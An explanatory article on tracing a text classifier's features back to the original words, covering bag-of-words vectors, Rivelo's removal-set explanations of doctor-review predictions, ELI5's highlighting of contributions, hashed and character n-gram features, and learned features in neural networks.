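# Linking a classifier's features back to the original text, images and other data

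## What is lost when data becomes a feature vector, and what would link it back?

A classifier is a model that assigns an item to a category, such as an email to spam or not spam, a sentence to a language, or a photograph of a leaf to a tree species. Classifiers work by arithmetic, so each item must first be converted into a list of numbers, called its feature vector. Each number is the value of one feature, a measurable property of the item such as whether the word "refund" occurs. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls this conversion "featurization".

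Converting data into a feature vector makes a classifier's work hard to check. Suppose a model classifies a complaint as praise. The person investigating the mistake can read the complaint, but the model's calculation ran on a vector with perhaps thousands of entries, so they need a way to connect the two. *Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) presents Rivelo, a visual tool for inspecting classifiers, and describes the panel that shows the original text next to its vector as a way to create a "semantic bridge". The phrase suits any visible connection between the numbers a classifier works on and the data behind them, whether text, images, sound or records.

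### A review that loses its "not"

A classifier that sorts reviews of doctors into favourable and unfavourable might receive the review "Dr. Lee was not great". A very simple way to turn this review into a vector is the bag of words, which records which words a text contains and ignores their order. *Feature extraction*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, describes the method. The method splits each text into tokens (here, words), gives each distinct token in the collection its own column, and counts how often it occurs in each document. A binary version replaces the counts with 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent.

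For this review, the software puts everything in lower case and discards the punctuation, which leaves "dr", "lee", "was", "not" and "great". Next it drops the stop words, common words that someone has listed in advance as carrying little content. In this example the list includes "was" and "not". The software then writes a 1 in the columns for "dr", "lee" and "great", and a 0 everywhere else. With an invented vocabulary of six words, the result looks like this:

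| Review | dr | great | lee | recommend | rude | wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Lee was not great | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Great, Dr. Lee! | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dr. Lee was rude | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows are identical. They omit word order, the negation and the exclamation mark that gave the second review its tone. A classifier whose only input is the row must give both reviews the same label. If one is a complaint and the other is praise, it will get one of them wrong, however much training data it has.

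The same problem occurs with real reviews. Tamagnini and colleagues trained a classifier on Yelp reviews of doctors, using 2,965 binary word features extracted after removing stop words. Among the negative reviews that the model had labelled positive because of "great", they found some where the reviewer had written "not great" and others where the reviewer had used the word sarcastically.

The stop-word list is partly to blame. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists and found that most include "not". Beyond a small core, the lists have little in common. They range from 24 to 988 words, and only 64 of the 2,066 distinct words appear on more than 80% of the lists. A few include "great", and removing that word too would reduce the running example to the doctor's name.

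Spelling can also determine whether a negation is kept. Some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) split contractions, so that "wasn't" becomes "was" and "n't", and Nothman and colleagues found "n't" on only one of the 52 stop-word lists. With such a tokenizer and a typical list, "Dr. Lee wasn't great" keeps its "n't", while "Dr. Lee was not great" loses its "not".

But keeping "not" helps only so much. "Was Dr. Lee not great!" is praise, yet it has exactly the same five words as the complaint. In an example from scikit-learn's developers, "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" become equal vectors. Their partial remedy is to count pairs of neighbouring words as well. The pair "is this" then occurs only in the question, but the number of columns grows from 9 to 21 for a collection of four short sentences. In the doctor reviews, a column for "not great"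 would catch the plainest complaints if "not" is still in the text when the software forms the pairs. That column would also be 1 for "Was Dr. Lee not great!", so the classifier would need another pair, such as "was not", to tell the praise from the complaint.

Words can also be lost because they are new. If a reviewer calls Dr. Lee "brusque" and no training review used that word, the feature vector has no column for it. A misspelt word is lost in the same way, unless the misspelling appeared in the training reviews, in which case it may get its own column with no connection to the correct spelling.

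Still, scikit-learn's developers call the method "surprisingly useful in practice", and two of its properties make it easier to link features back to the text. Every column has a name, so a 1 in the "great" column needs no interpreting. Nearly every value is also zero. A collection of 10,000 emails might have a vocabulary of 100,000 words, of which any one email uses between 100 and 1,000. The features with non-zero values, called active features, are therefore few enough to trace back to the text one at a time.

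### Numbers without names

A classifier built on a neural network can keep the word "not" and the order of the words. Its software also splits the text into tokens, but these may be pieces of words. In Google's example, "taller" can become "tall" and "er". The tokens then pass, as numbers, through hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between the input and the prediction. Each hidden layer consists of many small units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the incoming values and applies a fixed function to it. The result for a given input is the unit's activation.

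Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with a network of this kind that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science or technology. At the layer they chose, every token has a vector of 768 activations.

If the doctor reviews went through a similar network, "great" in "Dr. Lee was not great" would become 768 numbers. These could differ from the 768 for "great" in "Great, Dr. Lee!", because the calculation at each token draws on the tokens around it, so the difference between the two reviews can survive. But the activations don't have names as the columns of a bag of words do. The "great" column meant that the word was there, whereas nobody decided what the 412th of 768 activations should stand for. Kerrigan and colleagues deal with this by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the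 activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. These features are also unlabelled, so a person has to work out what each one responds to by looking at text.

The word "feature" can therefore mean either a property that somebody defined, such as the presence of a word, or a property that a network learned in training. A bag of words loses much of the review, but it is clear what each number means, so a semantic bridge only has to restore the missing context. The network's features tend to keep more of the review but are harder to interpret, and there the bridge has to explain what they mean.

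### Three ways back to the data

The most direct way to find out what lies behind an active feature is to locate the part of the current item that produced its value. For the "great" column, that part is characters 16 to 20 of "Dr. Lee was not great", counting from zero. The binary vector doesn't record these positions. It has a single 1 whether "great" occurs once or five times, at the start or at the end. To highlight the word, software must either have recorded its positions when making the vector or search the text again.

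Beyond locating the word, a tool can list other items that share the feature, to show what it means across a whole collection. For "great", these are other reviews containing the word, and reading a dozen of them soon turns up sarcastic ones. For a learned feature, such a list is often the only way to work out what the feature means. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that shows snippets from the articles on which a feature is active, by default those with the highest activations, and underlines each token in a colour that shows how strong the activation is. One feature was described from its snippets, which were full of sports statistics. The choice of snippets therefore affects the description someone arrives at. Five doctoral students tried the tool, and they commonly asked to see the whole article, because a few words on either side of a token did not always make the concept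 clear.

Reconstruction uses only the vector to find an input that could have produced it. With "dr", "lee" and "great" set to 1 and everything else at 0, a program could write "Great, Dr. Lee!" and match every number. It could also write the complaint, which has the same vector, so no method can recover which of the two the reviewer wrote. A program could at most guess which sentence is more usual. Richer vectors narrow the choice. An autoencoder is a network trained to do this kind of rebuilding. One half compresses the input into a smaller set of numbers, and the other half builds a copy from them. Google describes the copy as lossy, which for text means new wording that resembles the original without matching it. Reconstruction can therefore show how much information a vector retains, but it is an unreliable way to find out what a particular person wrote.

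Locating a word requires the original review. Showing similar items requires a collection that the model has already processed. Reconstruction is possible without the originals, but it requires either knowing how the vector was computed or having a second model trained to do the reconstruction.

### What a highlight can mean

Readers usually see all of this as a mark on the data, such as a word in bold, a coloured underline or a shaded patch of an image. The mark looks much the same whatever calculation produced it, and a reader can interpret it in three quite different ways.

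The weakest meaning a highlight can have is that the feature is present. In "Dr. Lee was not great", a tool that marks every active feature will mark "Dr", "Lee" and "great". These marks are accurate, but they don't show what influenced the classifier's decision. The column for "lee" is 1 in every review that mentions someone called Lee, and the trained model may give it no weight.

A stronger reading is that the feature affected the prediction. Since a feature can be present without affecting the output, someone has to examine how the output depends on it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) does this by experiment. Its method, LIME, makes many variants of a text with some of the words missing, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the variants most like the original counting for more. It then highlights the words with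 the largest weights, in a colour that shows which category they count towards. The method works even if the classifier's own features are unreadable, because the explanation uses a separate list of words present and absent, in effect a bag of words. In one example, a classifier separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on data held back from training, but the highlights for one message fell on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. A tool that marked every word present would not have singled out those three.

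The same experiment on the bag-of-words classifier would give an odd result for Dr. Lee. Deleting "not" changes nothing, since the software already discards it, but deleting "great" might well change the prediction. The highlight would then mark "great" in the colour for a favourable review, even though the sentence is unfavourable. This would correctly describe the classifier, and the reader could spot the classifier's error by seeing the unmarked "not" just before "great". A list of important words without the sentence would have hidden the error.

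Correlation can't replace this kind of test, because a feature can correlate with a label without the model relying on it. SAEfarer can rank features by how often the articles that activate them receive a given label. The sports-statistics feature has a strong relationship with correct sports predictions, which makes it a good candidate for a feature the model relies on. But a match report contains many other signs that it is about sport, and the model might assign the same label with that feature switched off. Kerrigan and colleagues describe these as features that correlate with predictions, and the ranking doesn't establish more than that.

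The remaining sense is that the marked data caused the feature to activate. This is always true for a bag of words, because only the word "great" can set the "great" column to 1. With a learned feature, a coloured line under a token shows where the activation occurred, but the cause may be elsewhere in the text. When users of SAEfarer copy a snippet into a test box, the activations may no longer match, because tokens outside the snippet had influenced them. A learned feature that responds to disappointment, for example, might reach its highest value on "great" in "Dr. Lee was not great". The underline would then go under "great", even though the feature activated because of "not".

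## How did Rivelo connect a classifier's decisions to the original reviews?

Unlike SAEfarer's users, Rivelo's users don't have to work out what a feature means, because Rivelo works only with features that people have defined. But they still need to know which words in a review the prediction depended on. To identify these words, Tamagnini and colleagues remove words from the review until the predicted label changes, and they built the interface around the results.

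Rivelo is meant for analysts who use a classifier but did not develop it. It does not need access to the model's internals, because it only submits vectors, gets back scores between 0 and 1, and compares each score with a threshold. In the doctor reviews, a score above the threshold means a positive label and one below it means a negative label.

### Removing words until the label changes

The method comes from Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, who wanted to explain to advertisers and web publishers why a classifier had labelled a page as adult content. They needed more than 2,000 of the model's highest-weighted words to account for even half of the pages, so they took one page at a time and looked for a small set of words whose removal changes that page's label. This removal set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would change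 the label by itself. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, call it a counterfactual explanation because it describes a version of the item that would have received a different label.

The software removes a word by changing its 1 in the vector to a 0. The review itself doesn't change, and the new vector may not match any sentence a person would write.

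Trying every combination of words is too slow. Ramon and colleagues tried it for a person whom a model had classified as male from the 34 films he had watched. The smallest removal set contained six films, and the search took almost two hours. There are 1,344,904 ways to choose six films out of 34. Martens and Provost's search tries removing each word by itself, keeps the removal that moves the score furthest towards the threshold, and then tries removing each remaining word as well. For the 34 films, going straight to six removals this way takes at most 189 trials.

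Martens and Provost proved that the first set this search finds is as small as possible if the classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up a fixed contribution for each word. The proof doesn't extend to models in which the effect of one word depends on others. The Rivelo study used a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and in a tree the effect of a word can depend on which other words are present.

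Tamagnini's master's thesis, *Visual Analytics for Machine Learning* (2017), describes Rivelo's version of the search step by step. Suppose a review reads "Dr. Lee is great and so friendly", and only "dr", "lee", "great" and "friendly" are active. An invented classifier starts from 0.35, adds 0.10 if "dr" is present and 0.45 if at least one of "great" and "friendly" is present, and ignores "lee". The review scores 0.90, and the threshold is 0.60. The table shows what the score would be after removing each word next.

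| Round | dr | lee | great | friendly | Word removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | dr |
| 2 | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | lee (random choice) |
| 3 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | great (random choice) |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0.35 | friendly |

In the first round, only removing "dr" changes the score, so Rivelo removes it. After that, no single removal changes the score, because either "great" or "friendly" is enough to keep it the same. Rivelo then removes a word at random and continues. It would stop if every possible removal moved the score away from the threshold. Here the label flips in the fourth round, when no words are left.

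Rivelo next puts back the words whose removal was not needed to change the label. At each step it puts back the word that leaves the score furthest on the new side of the threshold. It starts with "lee", which leaves the score at 0.35, and then "dr", which raises it to 0.45, so the label is still negative. Putting back either "great" or "friendly" would raise the score to 0.90 and restore the positive label, so Rivelo stops, and those two words are the removal set.

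The set doesn't include "dr", even though it was the only word whose removal changed the score by itself. Removing only "great" or only "friendly" had no effect. A removal set contains words that can overturn the label when removed together, and it doesn't rank words by influence.

Tamagnini and colleagues introduced the random choices because, they say, the original algorithm discards an item when no single removal moves the score towards the threshold. Martens and Provost's published pseudocode contains no such rule. Ramon and colleagues, who wrote their own implementation, describe the original algorithm as picking a random feature in this situation and continuing. In their tests across 13 data sets, the search found removal sets of up to 30 features for an average of 98.96% of the items labelled by linear models, but only 88.49% of those labelled by nonlinear ones, because bad random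 choices used up its limit of 50 rounds.

Putting words back also has a precedent in Martens and Provost, who describe an optional step that prunes unnecessary words from a set, though they never saw a need for it in their own experiments. A program that removes words at random practically needs such a step. But Rivelo tests the words one at a time, so with a random forest it can still miss a smaller set of words.

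An item may also have several removal sets. With a linear model, Martens and Provost found an average of 25 per web page, even though they stopped expanding the search once they had ten. Rivelo keeps one set per review, so a word's position in its list depends partly on which set the search happened to find. A word missing from that set might belong to another that works equally well.

### From a list of words to the text

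An analyst using Rivelo starts with a list of words, ranked by the number of removal sets that contain them. Each word has a coloured dot, which shows whether it tends to go with positive or negative labels, and two bars, which show its number of removal sets and number of errors. Sorting by errors puts the words involved in the most mistakes at the top.

Selecting "Dr.", for example, opens a panel with every removal set that contains it. Some consist of "Dr." alone, and others combine it with words such as "great" or "recommend". Each set has small cells beside it, one for each review it explains. Blue cells are positive predictions, red cells are negative, and a cross marks a prediction that disagrees with the reviewer's star rating. This lets the analyst see whether the errors occur mostly with "Dr." alone or with one of the combinations.

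Clicking on a set or a cell shows the vectors of its reviews. Each vector is a horizontal strip with a narrow slot for every feature (2,965 in the Yelp study). A dark line marks an active feature, and a green line marks one that is also in the removal set. The strips give a rough idea of how many words two reviews share, but a person can't identify individual words from them. Tamagnini and colleagues also concede that the strips don't directly explain why similar reviews can have different outcomes.

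Rivelo shows the original review in its last panel, the "semantic bridge". This panel connects the text to "the abstract representation used by the classifier" and to the strip that depicts it. According to the paper, an image could replace the text if the classifier worked on images.

The paper is less clear about which words the panel marks. In the body text, Tamagnini and colleagues write that they highlight "the words that correspond to the features contained in the vector", but in the caption to the picture of the interface they describe bold type on the explanation feature, meaning the word in the removal set. Highlighting every word in the vector shows only which words are present, whereas bolding the removal set shows the words whose removal would change the label.

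Rivelo may use two kinds of mark, since its strips already use colour to separate active features from the removal set. The project's GitHub page, nyuvis' *rivelo*, links to a demo but contains no source code that would show whether it does.

### The doctor reviews

Tamagnini and colleagues collected 5,000 Yelp reviews of doctors. They labeled reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, which left 4,356 reviews, about 76% of them positive. They then applied stemming, which reduces related words to a common stem, so that "recommended" and "recommend" count as the same feature.

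Their random forest had an AUC of 0.875, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen positive review higher than a randomly chosen negative one 87.5% of the time. They set the threshold at 0.6, the value that produced the fewest errors on the training data.

The first pass took about an hour and a half and found removal sets of up to five words for 64% of the reviews. Tamagnini and colleagues discard longer sets because people can't easily interpret them, but Rivelo first tries to shorten them by putting words back. This second stage took another hour and a half. It started with 1,563 sets that were too long and produced short enough sets for 542 more reviews, which raised the share of explained reviews to 76.52%.

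The increase of 12 percentage points measures the benefit of putting words back, because the 64% comes from Rivelo's own first pass. Tamagnini and colleagues instead present the increase as a gain over Martens and Provost's algorithm.

The figures also imply that the search could flip the label of nearly every review. It left out almost a quarter of them because their removal sets were still longer than five words. Martens and Provost say that a document may have no short removal set because it contains either many words that each provide weak evidence for its label or many that each provide strong evidence. When they allowed up to 30 words, they could explain 90.3% of the pages that their linear model had wrongly labelled as adult, but only 76.0% of those it had labelled correctly. If the doctor reviews behave in the same way, the interface will tend to leave out reviews with a lot of evidence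 on one side, such as long and enthusiastic ones.

Rivelo's error bars could also make some words look more reliable than they would be on new reviews, because the explained reviews may include training data, on which models usually make fewer mistakes. Tamagnini and colleagues call the explained reviews a test set, but 542 reviews are about 12% of that set only if it includes nearly all 4,356. They don't describe how they divided the reviews between training and testing.

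Rivelo also handles only two labels and only features that are either present or absent. Predicting a star rating from one to five would need a different method, as would using a review's length as a feature. A removal set can contain only words that are in the review, so it cannot show that the forest labelled a review positive partly because "rude" was missing. The approach suits other data with present or absent features, such as the drugs a patient has received. Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017) went on to apply it with a group of healthcare professionals in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*.

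### What the analysts learned by reading

Many of the words near the top of the list, such as "friendly", "love" and "recommend", unsurprisingly supported positive predictions. But "Dr." was also near the top, and removing it turned many positive predictions negative, even though a doctor's title doesn't express praise.

Pleased reviewers tended to name the doctor, as in "Dr. Lee", whereas those complaining tended to write "the doctor", which may explain why the classifier treated "Dr." as a sign of a positive review. Most of the negative reviews that it labelled positive because of "Dr." were exceptions to this pattern. One reads "Dr. is very nice but the staff is rude", with no name after the title. The classifier had no feature for whether a name follows "Dr.", so it could not distinguish this use from the usual one.

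The text of the reviews explained why the word "call" usually supported negative predictions. The reviewers had phoned the doctor's office and received poor service. In a similar case, Martens and Provost were puzzled to find "welcome" in the removal set for an adult web page, until they considered that such sites often open with a welcome message asking visitors to confirm their age.

"Dentist" was harder to explain. It also supported negative predictions, but with more errors, and some of the reviews it helped to misclassify contained phrases such as "awesome dentist". Reading these reviews showed that the predictions were wrong, but not why the forest had learned to associate "dentist" with negative reviews. Tamagnini leaves that for a developer to investigate.

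The word "great" appeared in the most removal sets. The original text showed that it was sometimes sarcastic or part of "not great", which the vector had lost. Tamagnini describes the same problem with "recommend" in reviews by people who did not recommend the doctor.

The removals are experiments on the classifier that anyone with access to it could repeat. But the explanation about "Dr." and "the doctor" is a claim about how people write reviews, which the analysts based on reading several of them. Martens and Provost similarly distinguish between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works.

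The claim about "Dr." is plausible, and a developer could easily check it by counting how often each form occurs at each star rating. The developer could also test the suspected cause of the "not great" errors by adding a column for the phrase, retraining the forest, and seeing whether the errors disappear. Tamagnini and colleagues suggest that detecting negation might improve the classifier, but they report neither test.

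Their paper also had no user study. Tamagnini's thesis, from later the same year, describes a small one. He recruited 14 graduate students at Sapienza University of Rome, although his charts of the results cover 12. After a demonstration and some practice, each student had 20 minutes to find five patterns in the classifier's behaviour.

Students found several things that the original analysis had not mentioned. The stemming had wrongly reduced "careless" to "care", which made a complaint look like praise. The word "fine" supported negative predictions, apparently because reviewers used it in phrases like "just fine". Students also noticed that the classifier made many errors on reviews whose removal set contained only "desk", but correctly labelled as negative all the reviews explained by "desk" and "rude" together.

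Tamagnini calls the study indicative, and its design can't support a stronger claim because all the students had the full interface, including the text. The results therefore don't show how much the students would have found without the text.

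## How does software find the words behind an active feature?

A feature vector doesn't record where its words appear, so a highlighter has to find their positions in the original text. ELI5, an open-source Python library for inspecting classifiers, does this by analysing the text again. Its colours also show how much each word raised or lowered the score, which a removal set doesn't show.

### From the text to a column and back

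Suppose a review reads "Great doctor, great staff". The software first normalises the text, here by converting it to lower case, and then splits it into tokens. For each token it records the character offsets, the positions where the token starts and ends. Programmers usually count from zero and give the end as the position just after the last character, so the two occurrences of "great" have the offsets 0–5 and 14–19.

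The software then looks up the token's column in its vocabulary and adds 1 to that column's count. If it also stores the token's character offsets under that column, it builds an index like the one in a book. To show the words behind an active feature, the software looks up the feature's column and colours the characters at the stored offsets.

The strength of the colour depends on the classifier. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes

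score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the value of the first feature and w₁ is the weight that the classifier learned for it. The bias, b, is a constant that the classifier adds whatever the text contains. The product of a feature's weight and its value is what ELI5 calls its contribution. With invented weights and a bias of 0.1, the review looks like this:

| Column | Offsets | Value | Weight | Contribution |
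|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0–5, 14–19 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| doctor | 6–12 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| staff | 20–25 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The score is 0.1 + 1.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.2.

The word "great" occurs twice but has a single contribution of 1.4. If a highlighter gave each occurrence the full 1.4, the word would seem to contribute 2.8, so giving each 0.7 is more accurate. Halving doesn't work for a binary vector, where the column holds 1 however often the word occurs. Deleting one "great" would then leave the score unchanged, while deleting both would remove the whole contribution, so neither occurrence has a separate share.

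ELI5's tutorial *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline* applies the same arithmetic to real text. It classifies messages from four newsgroups (early online discussion groups) about atheism, Christianity, computer graphics and medicine. The classifier is a logistic regression, a linear model that computes a score for each group and converts the scores into probabilities. For a test message about kidney stones, the highlighted words contribute a total of 8.958 to the medicine score and the bias is −5.013, which gives a score of 3.945 and a probability of 98.9%.

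ELI5 colours positive contributions green and negative ones red, and shows the exact number when the reader points at a word. The colouring makes weak evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. According to the formula in ELI5's source code, a word with a tenth of the largest weight gets about a fifth of the full colour.

### When words and columns don't match

Offsets are correct only for the version of the text in which the software counted them. If the normalising step expands "Dr." to "Doctor", then "great" in "Dr. Lee was not great" moves from 16–21 to 19–24. In the original review, the new offsets would highlight only "at".

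In a help thread for the search engine Typesense, a user reported an error of this kind. A search for "varicon" found "var(--icon)" but highlighted only "var(--i". The highlighted part is seven characters long, the same as "varicon", which suggests that the software measured the word after removing the punctuation. The user later found that the error occurred reliably only with longer strings.

ELI5 avoids the problem by displaying the normalised text instead of the original, which is why the kidney-stone message appears entirely in lower case. The highlights always line up with the displayed text, but the reader doesn't see the capitals or anything else that the normalising step removed. The Python library medkit keeps the original usable by recording where the text came from and updating that record whenever one of its functions inserts, removes or replaces characters.

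Software can still find stemmed words in the text if it records their offsets before shortening them. The column for "recommend" then collects the positions of "recommend", "recommended" and "recommending", and the highlight covers each word as the reviewer wrote it. A user who looks up the column for "care" can see "careless" in the text and notice the stemmer's mistake. Searching the text for the stem is less reliable because a stem may not be a word. For example, common stemmers turn "happy" into "happi". A bug report for the web publishing system Drupal describes a search page that looked for exact keywords and so failed to find stemmed ones. Elastic's *how es highlighters work internally* describes a safer approach for text without stored offsets, which is to analyze the original text again and build a small temporary index.

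A feature made of two words needs a start and end offset for each word. Snyk's *How to use the eli5.base.WeightedSpans function in eli5* reproduces some of ELI5's automated tests, which use the sentence "I see: a leaning lemon tree". In one test, the feature "leaning lemon" has the offsets 9–16 and 17–22, and "lemon tree" has 17–22 and 23–27. Because "lemon" belongs to both features, its colour has to combine them.

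The words in a pair may not be neighbours in the text. If the software drops "was" and "not" before it forms pairs, "Dr. Lee was not great" produces the pair "lee great", whose words are at character offsets 4–7 and 16–21. A highlighter that coloured everything from 4 to 21 would also colour "was not", which the classifier never received.

The opposite mistake is to look for the two words separately. North, in *[feature request] ts_headline should have an option to highlight only full matches*, reported this problem with the PostgreSQL database. A search for "some" followed directly by "words" also highlighted both words in "some more words".

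According to *scikit-learn*, a page of ELI5's documentation, developers may change the preprocessing and the pattern that defines a word, but highlighting doesn't work if they supply their own tokenizer. This is probably because such a tokenizer returns a list of tokens without their positions. Developers often add stemming through a custom tokenizer, so they lose the highlights.

### Overlapping pieces of words

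Some classifiers use short sequences of characters, called character n-grams, as features instead of whole words. These classifiers handle misspellings better, because a misspelt word still shares most of its sequences with the correct one. But the sequences overlap, so most letters belong to several features.

Suppose a classifier uses three-letter sequences, and the only two that matter in "stone" are "sto", which contributes 0.6, and "ton", which contributes −0.3. To colour the word, software can divide each contribution equally among the sequence's three letters and then add up the shares for each letter.

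| | s | t | o | n | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from "sto" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| from "ton" | | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The letters' scores add up to 0.3, the same as the two features' contributions combined. If every letter received the full contribution of each sequence it belongs to, the scores would add up to 0.9. Dividing the contributions keeps the total right, but it can hide opposing contributions. The pale green on "t" and "o" looks like weak evidence, but it comes from one feature for the category and another against it. If "ton" had a contribution of −0.6, those two letters would have no colour.

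ELI5 also works with one number per character, and draws neighbouring characters together if their numbers are equal. Turning on its "preserve_density" setting spreads a feature's weight over the feature's length. ELI5's developers recommend this for character sequences but not for words, where it would make a long word look paler than a short one with the same contribution.

Colouring individual characters can reveal which part of a word matters, a detail that whole-word highlights miss. Another tutorial, ELI5's *TextExplainer*, examines a medical classifier that uses sequences of four and five characters, and shows that only the first part of "medication" was important.

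Overlapping tokens can also corrupt the displayed text. Apache Lucene's *highlighter problems with overlapping tokens* documents a bug in a widely used search library, where "iPod" was split into the tokens "i", "pod" and "ipod", and the highlighter printed "iipod". Software can avoid this by computing a colour for each character first, then drawing the text once.

### Getting names back from hashed columns

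A vocabulary of words and word pairs can take up a lot of memory, and feature hashing avoids storing one. A hash function converts each word or word pair into a number, always the same one for the same text, and that number determines its column. scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_extraction.text.HashingVectorizer* uses 1,048,576 columns by default. The columns have no names and the function can't be reversed, so a column number alone doesn't identify a word.

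ELI5 recovers the words behind hashed features by hashing every word in some sample documents and recording which column each word lands in. To explain a single message, ELI5 needs only the message itself, because it contains every word that could have set its columns.

Finding the words behind the classifier's largest weights is harder, because they could come from anywhere in the training data. The newsgroup tutorial used a random sample a tenth the size of the training set. Some important columns matched no word in the sample, so ELI5 could only label them "FEATURE" with a column number. With a larger sample, ELI5 would name more of them.

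More documents don't help with collisions, which occur when several words land in the same column. If a collection contains 100,000 different words and the function spreads them evenly over the default number of columns, about 9% of the words will share a column with another. ELI5 shows the word that is most frequent in the sample and hides the others behind an ellipsis. This is only a guess at which word matters most, because the classifier learned one weight for the whole column.

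If a message contains only one of two words that share a column, ELI5 can highlight the right one, but the weight may partly reflect training messages that contained the other. If the message contains both, ELI5 highlights both. In one of the tests that Snyk reproduces, "tre" and "ree" share a column with a contribution of −4. Each sequence is listed with −4, but the total for the highlighted text includes it only once.

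By default, scikit-learn's hashing also gives each word a plus or minus sign, so that words in the same column sometimes cancel out. A word with a minus sign has the value −1, so a weight of −2 contributes +2. ELI5 can correct the sign when it lists the weights, but if the known words in a column have different signs, no single correction is right for all of them.

### Features with no place in the text

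Some contributions to a score have no position in the text, and ELI5 lists them in a separate table. The table always includes the bias, and leaving it out can mislead. For example, the words of the kidney-stone message add 1.743 to the score for the atheism group, so the highlights together lean slightly towards atheism. The bias of −10.453 lowers the score to about −8.71, and the classifier gives atheism almost no chance.

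Absent words have no position either. In a linear model that counts words, an absent word has the value zero and contributes nothing. Its absence matters only by comparison, because a review without "rude" avoids the penalty for that word. A decision tree, however, can test whether a word is missing. ELI5 follows the item's path through the tree and credits each change in the score to the feature tested at that step. If the score rises from 0.76 to 0.80 because a review doesn't contain "rude", ELI5 credits that feature with +0.04, but there is no word to colour. The same can happen in every tree of a random forest, such as the one in the Rivelo study.

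A document's length is a property of the whole text, so it can't be traced to particular words. ELI5's developers tested this with an artificial classifier that labels a message as medical if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. They explained its predictions with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's answers on altered versions of the text. The simple model, which used only words and word pairs, highlighted "medication" but missed the length rule. It matched the classifier's answers on about 79% of the altered texts, with texts closer to the original counting for more.

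When the developers added features for odd and even length to the simple model, the agreement rose to 100%. The table then contained a row for even length with a contribution of −3.037, next to +8.590 for the highlighted text. The developers knew what to add because they had written the rule. With a real classifier, low agreement would suggest that a feature was missing but wouldn't identify it.

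Other classifiers compress the word columns before making a prediction. One in the same tutorial reduces each message to 100 numbers, each combining many words. Software can still find every word in the text, but the classifier's weights no longer correspond to individual words, so ELI5 uses LIME for this classifier too.

### Email addresses as medical evidence

The highlights in the kidney-stone message showed ELI5's developers that the classifier had learned parts of email addresses. The message's header gave the sender's name, his ucsd.edu address and the computer he had posted from. The developers had already measured an accuracy of 0.891 on 1,502 test messages, which did not reveal the problem.

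Removing the headers and footers from both the training and test messages and retraining the classifier reduced its accuracy to 0.852, or about 58 more errors. Roughly 48 of these were on messages about Christianity, of which the original classifier recognised 98% and the retrained one only 86%.

The lower figure is still the fairer measure of how well the classifier recognises a subject. If the same people or institutions appear in both the training and test messages, a classifier can do well on the test by learning who writes about what, which is no help with a message from someone new. Removing the addresses made the test harder but closer to the task the classifier was supposed to learn.

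The developers conclude that the second classifier is probably better on unseen messages, although they didn't test it on messages from new senders. They mention that they could do so by splitting the data so that related messages are never in both the training and the test set. They would expect the first classifier to do worse on such a test and the cleaning to raise accuracy. They didn't try it because it wasn't obvious how to group the messages.

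The automatic cleaning may also have caused part of the fall by removing relevant text. In the kidney-stone message, it cut the signature and also the last paragraph, in which the writer says that the painkiller Demerol had worked. If the same thing happened in other messages, the second classifier had less relevant text to use.

The new highlights showed that words such as "do" and "my" had high weights, perhaps because words that occur in almost every message can act as a second bias. The medicine score for the kidney-stone message was now only 0.031. Removing stop words raised the accuracy to 0.871. Giving less weight to words that occur in many messages (TF-IDF) raised it to 0.892 without a stop-word list and 0.893 with one.

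The highest accuracy in the tutorial, 0.899, came from a classifier that used hashed words and word pairs. When the developers recovered the names of its columns, they found the pair "rutgers edu" among the important features for Christianity. The pair came from email addresses in the lines people quote when they reply, which the cleaning had not removed. The developers suggest removing quoted text or replacing every address with the same placeholder. They tried neither, so it is unclear how much of the 0.899 depended on the addresses.

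## How can a feature that a neural network learned be tied to words?

ELI5 can highlight the words behind a column because somebody decided which word, word pair or run of letters the column counts. Nobody makes that decision for the features a neural network learns, but in one fairly simple kind of network, software can still find the exact words that set a feature's value.

### One winning phrase per filter

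This network is the text version of the convolutional neural network (CNN). It first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. It then applies filters, each a small grid of learned weights covering, say, three neighbouring words. Each filter moves along the text one word at a time and scores every group of three words, known as an n-gram. The next step, max-pooling, keeps only the highest score from each filter. These scores form a feature vector, which the last layer uses to compute a score for each class.

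Since each value comes from a single n-gram, software only has to record which one produced it. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) also divides the n-gram's score among its words. A filter has separate weights for each word position, so each word gets its own score, and these add up to the n-gram's score. In a network trained on reviews of electronic products, one filter's top phrase was "poorly designed junk". "Poorly" scored 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87, for a total of 7.31. A highlighter could therefore colour "poorly" strongly and the other two words faintly.

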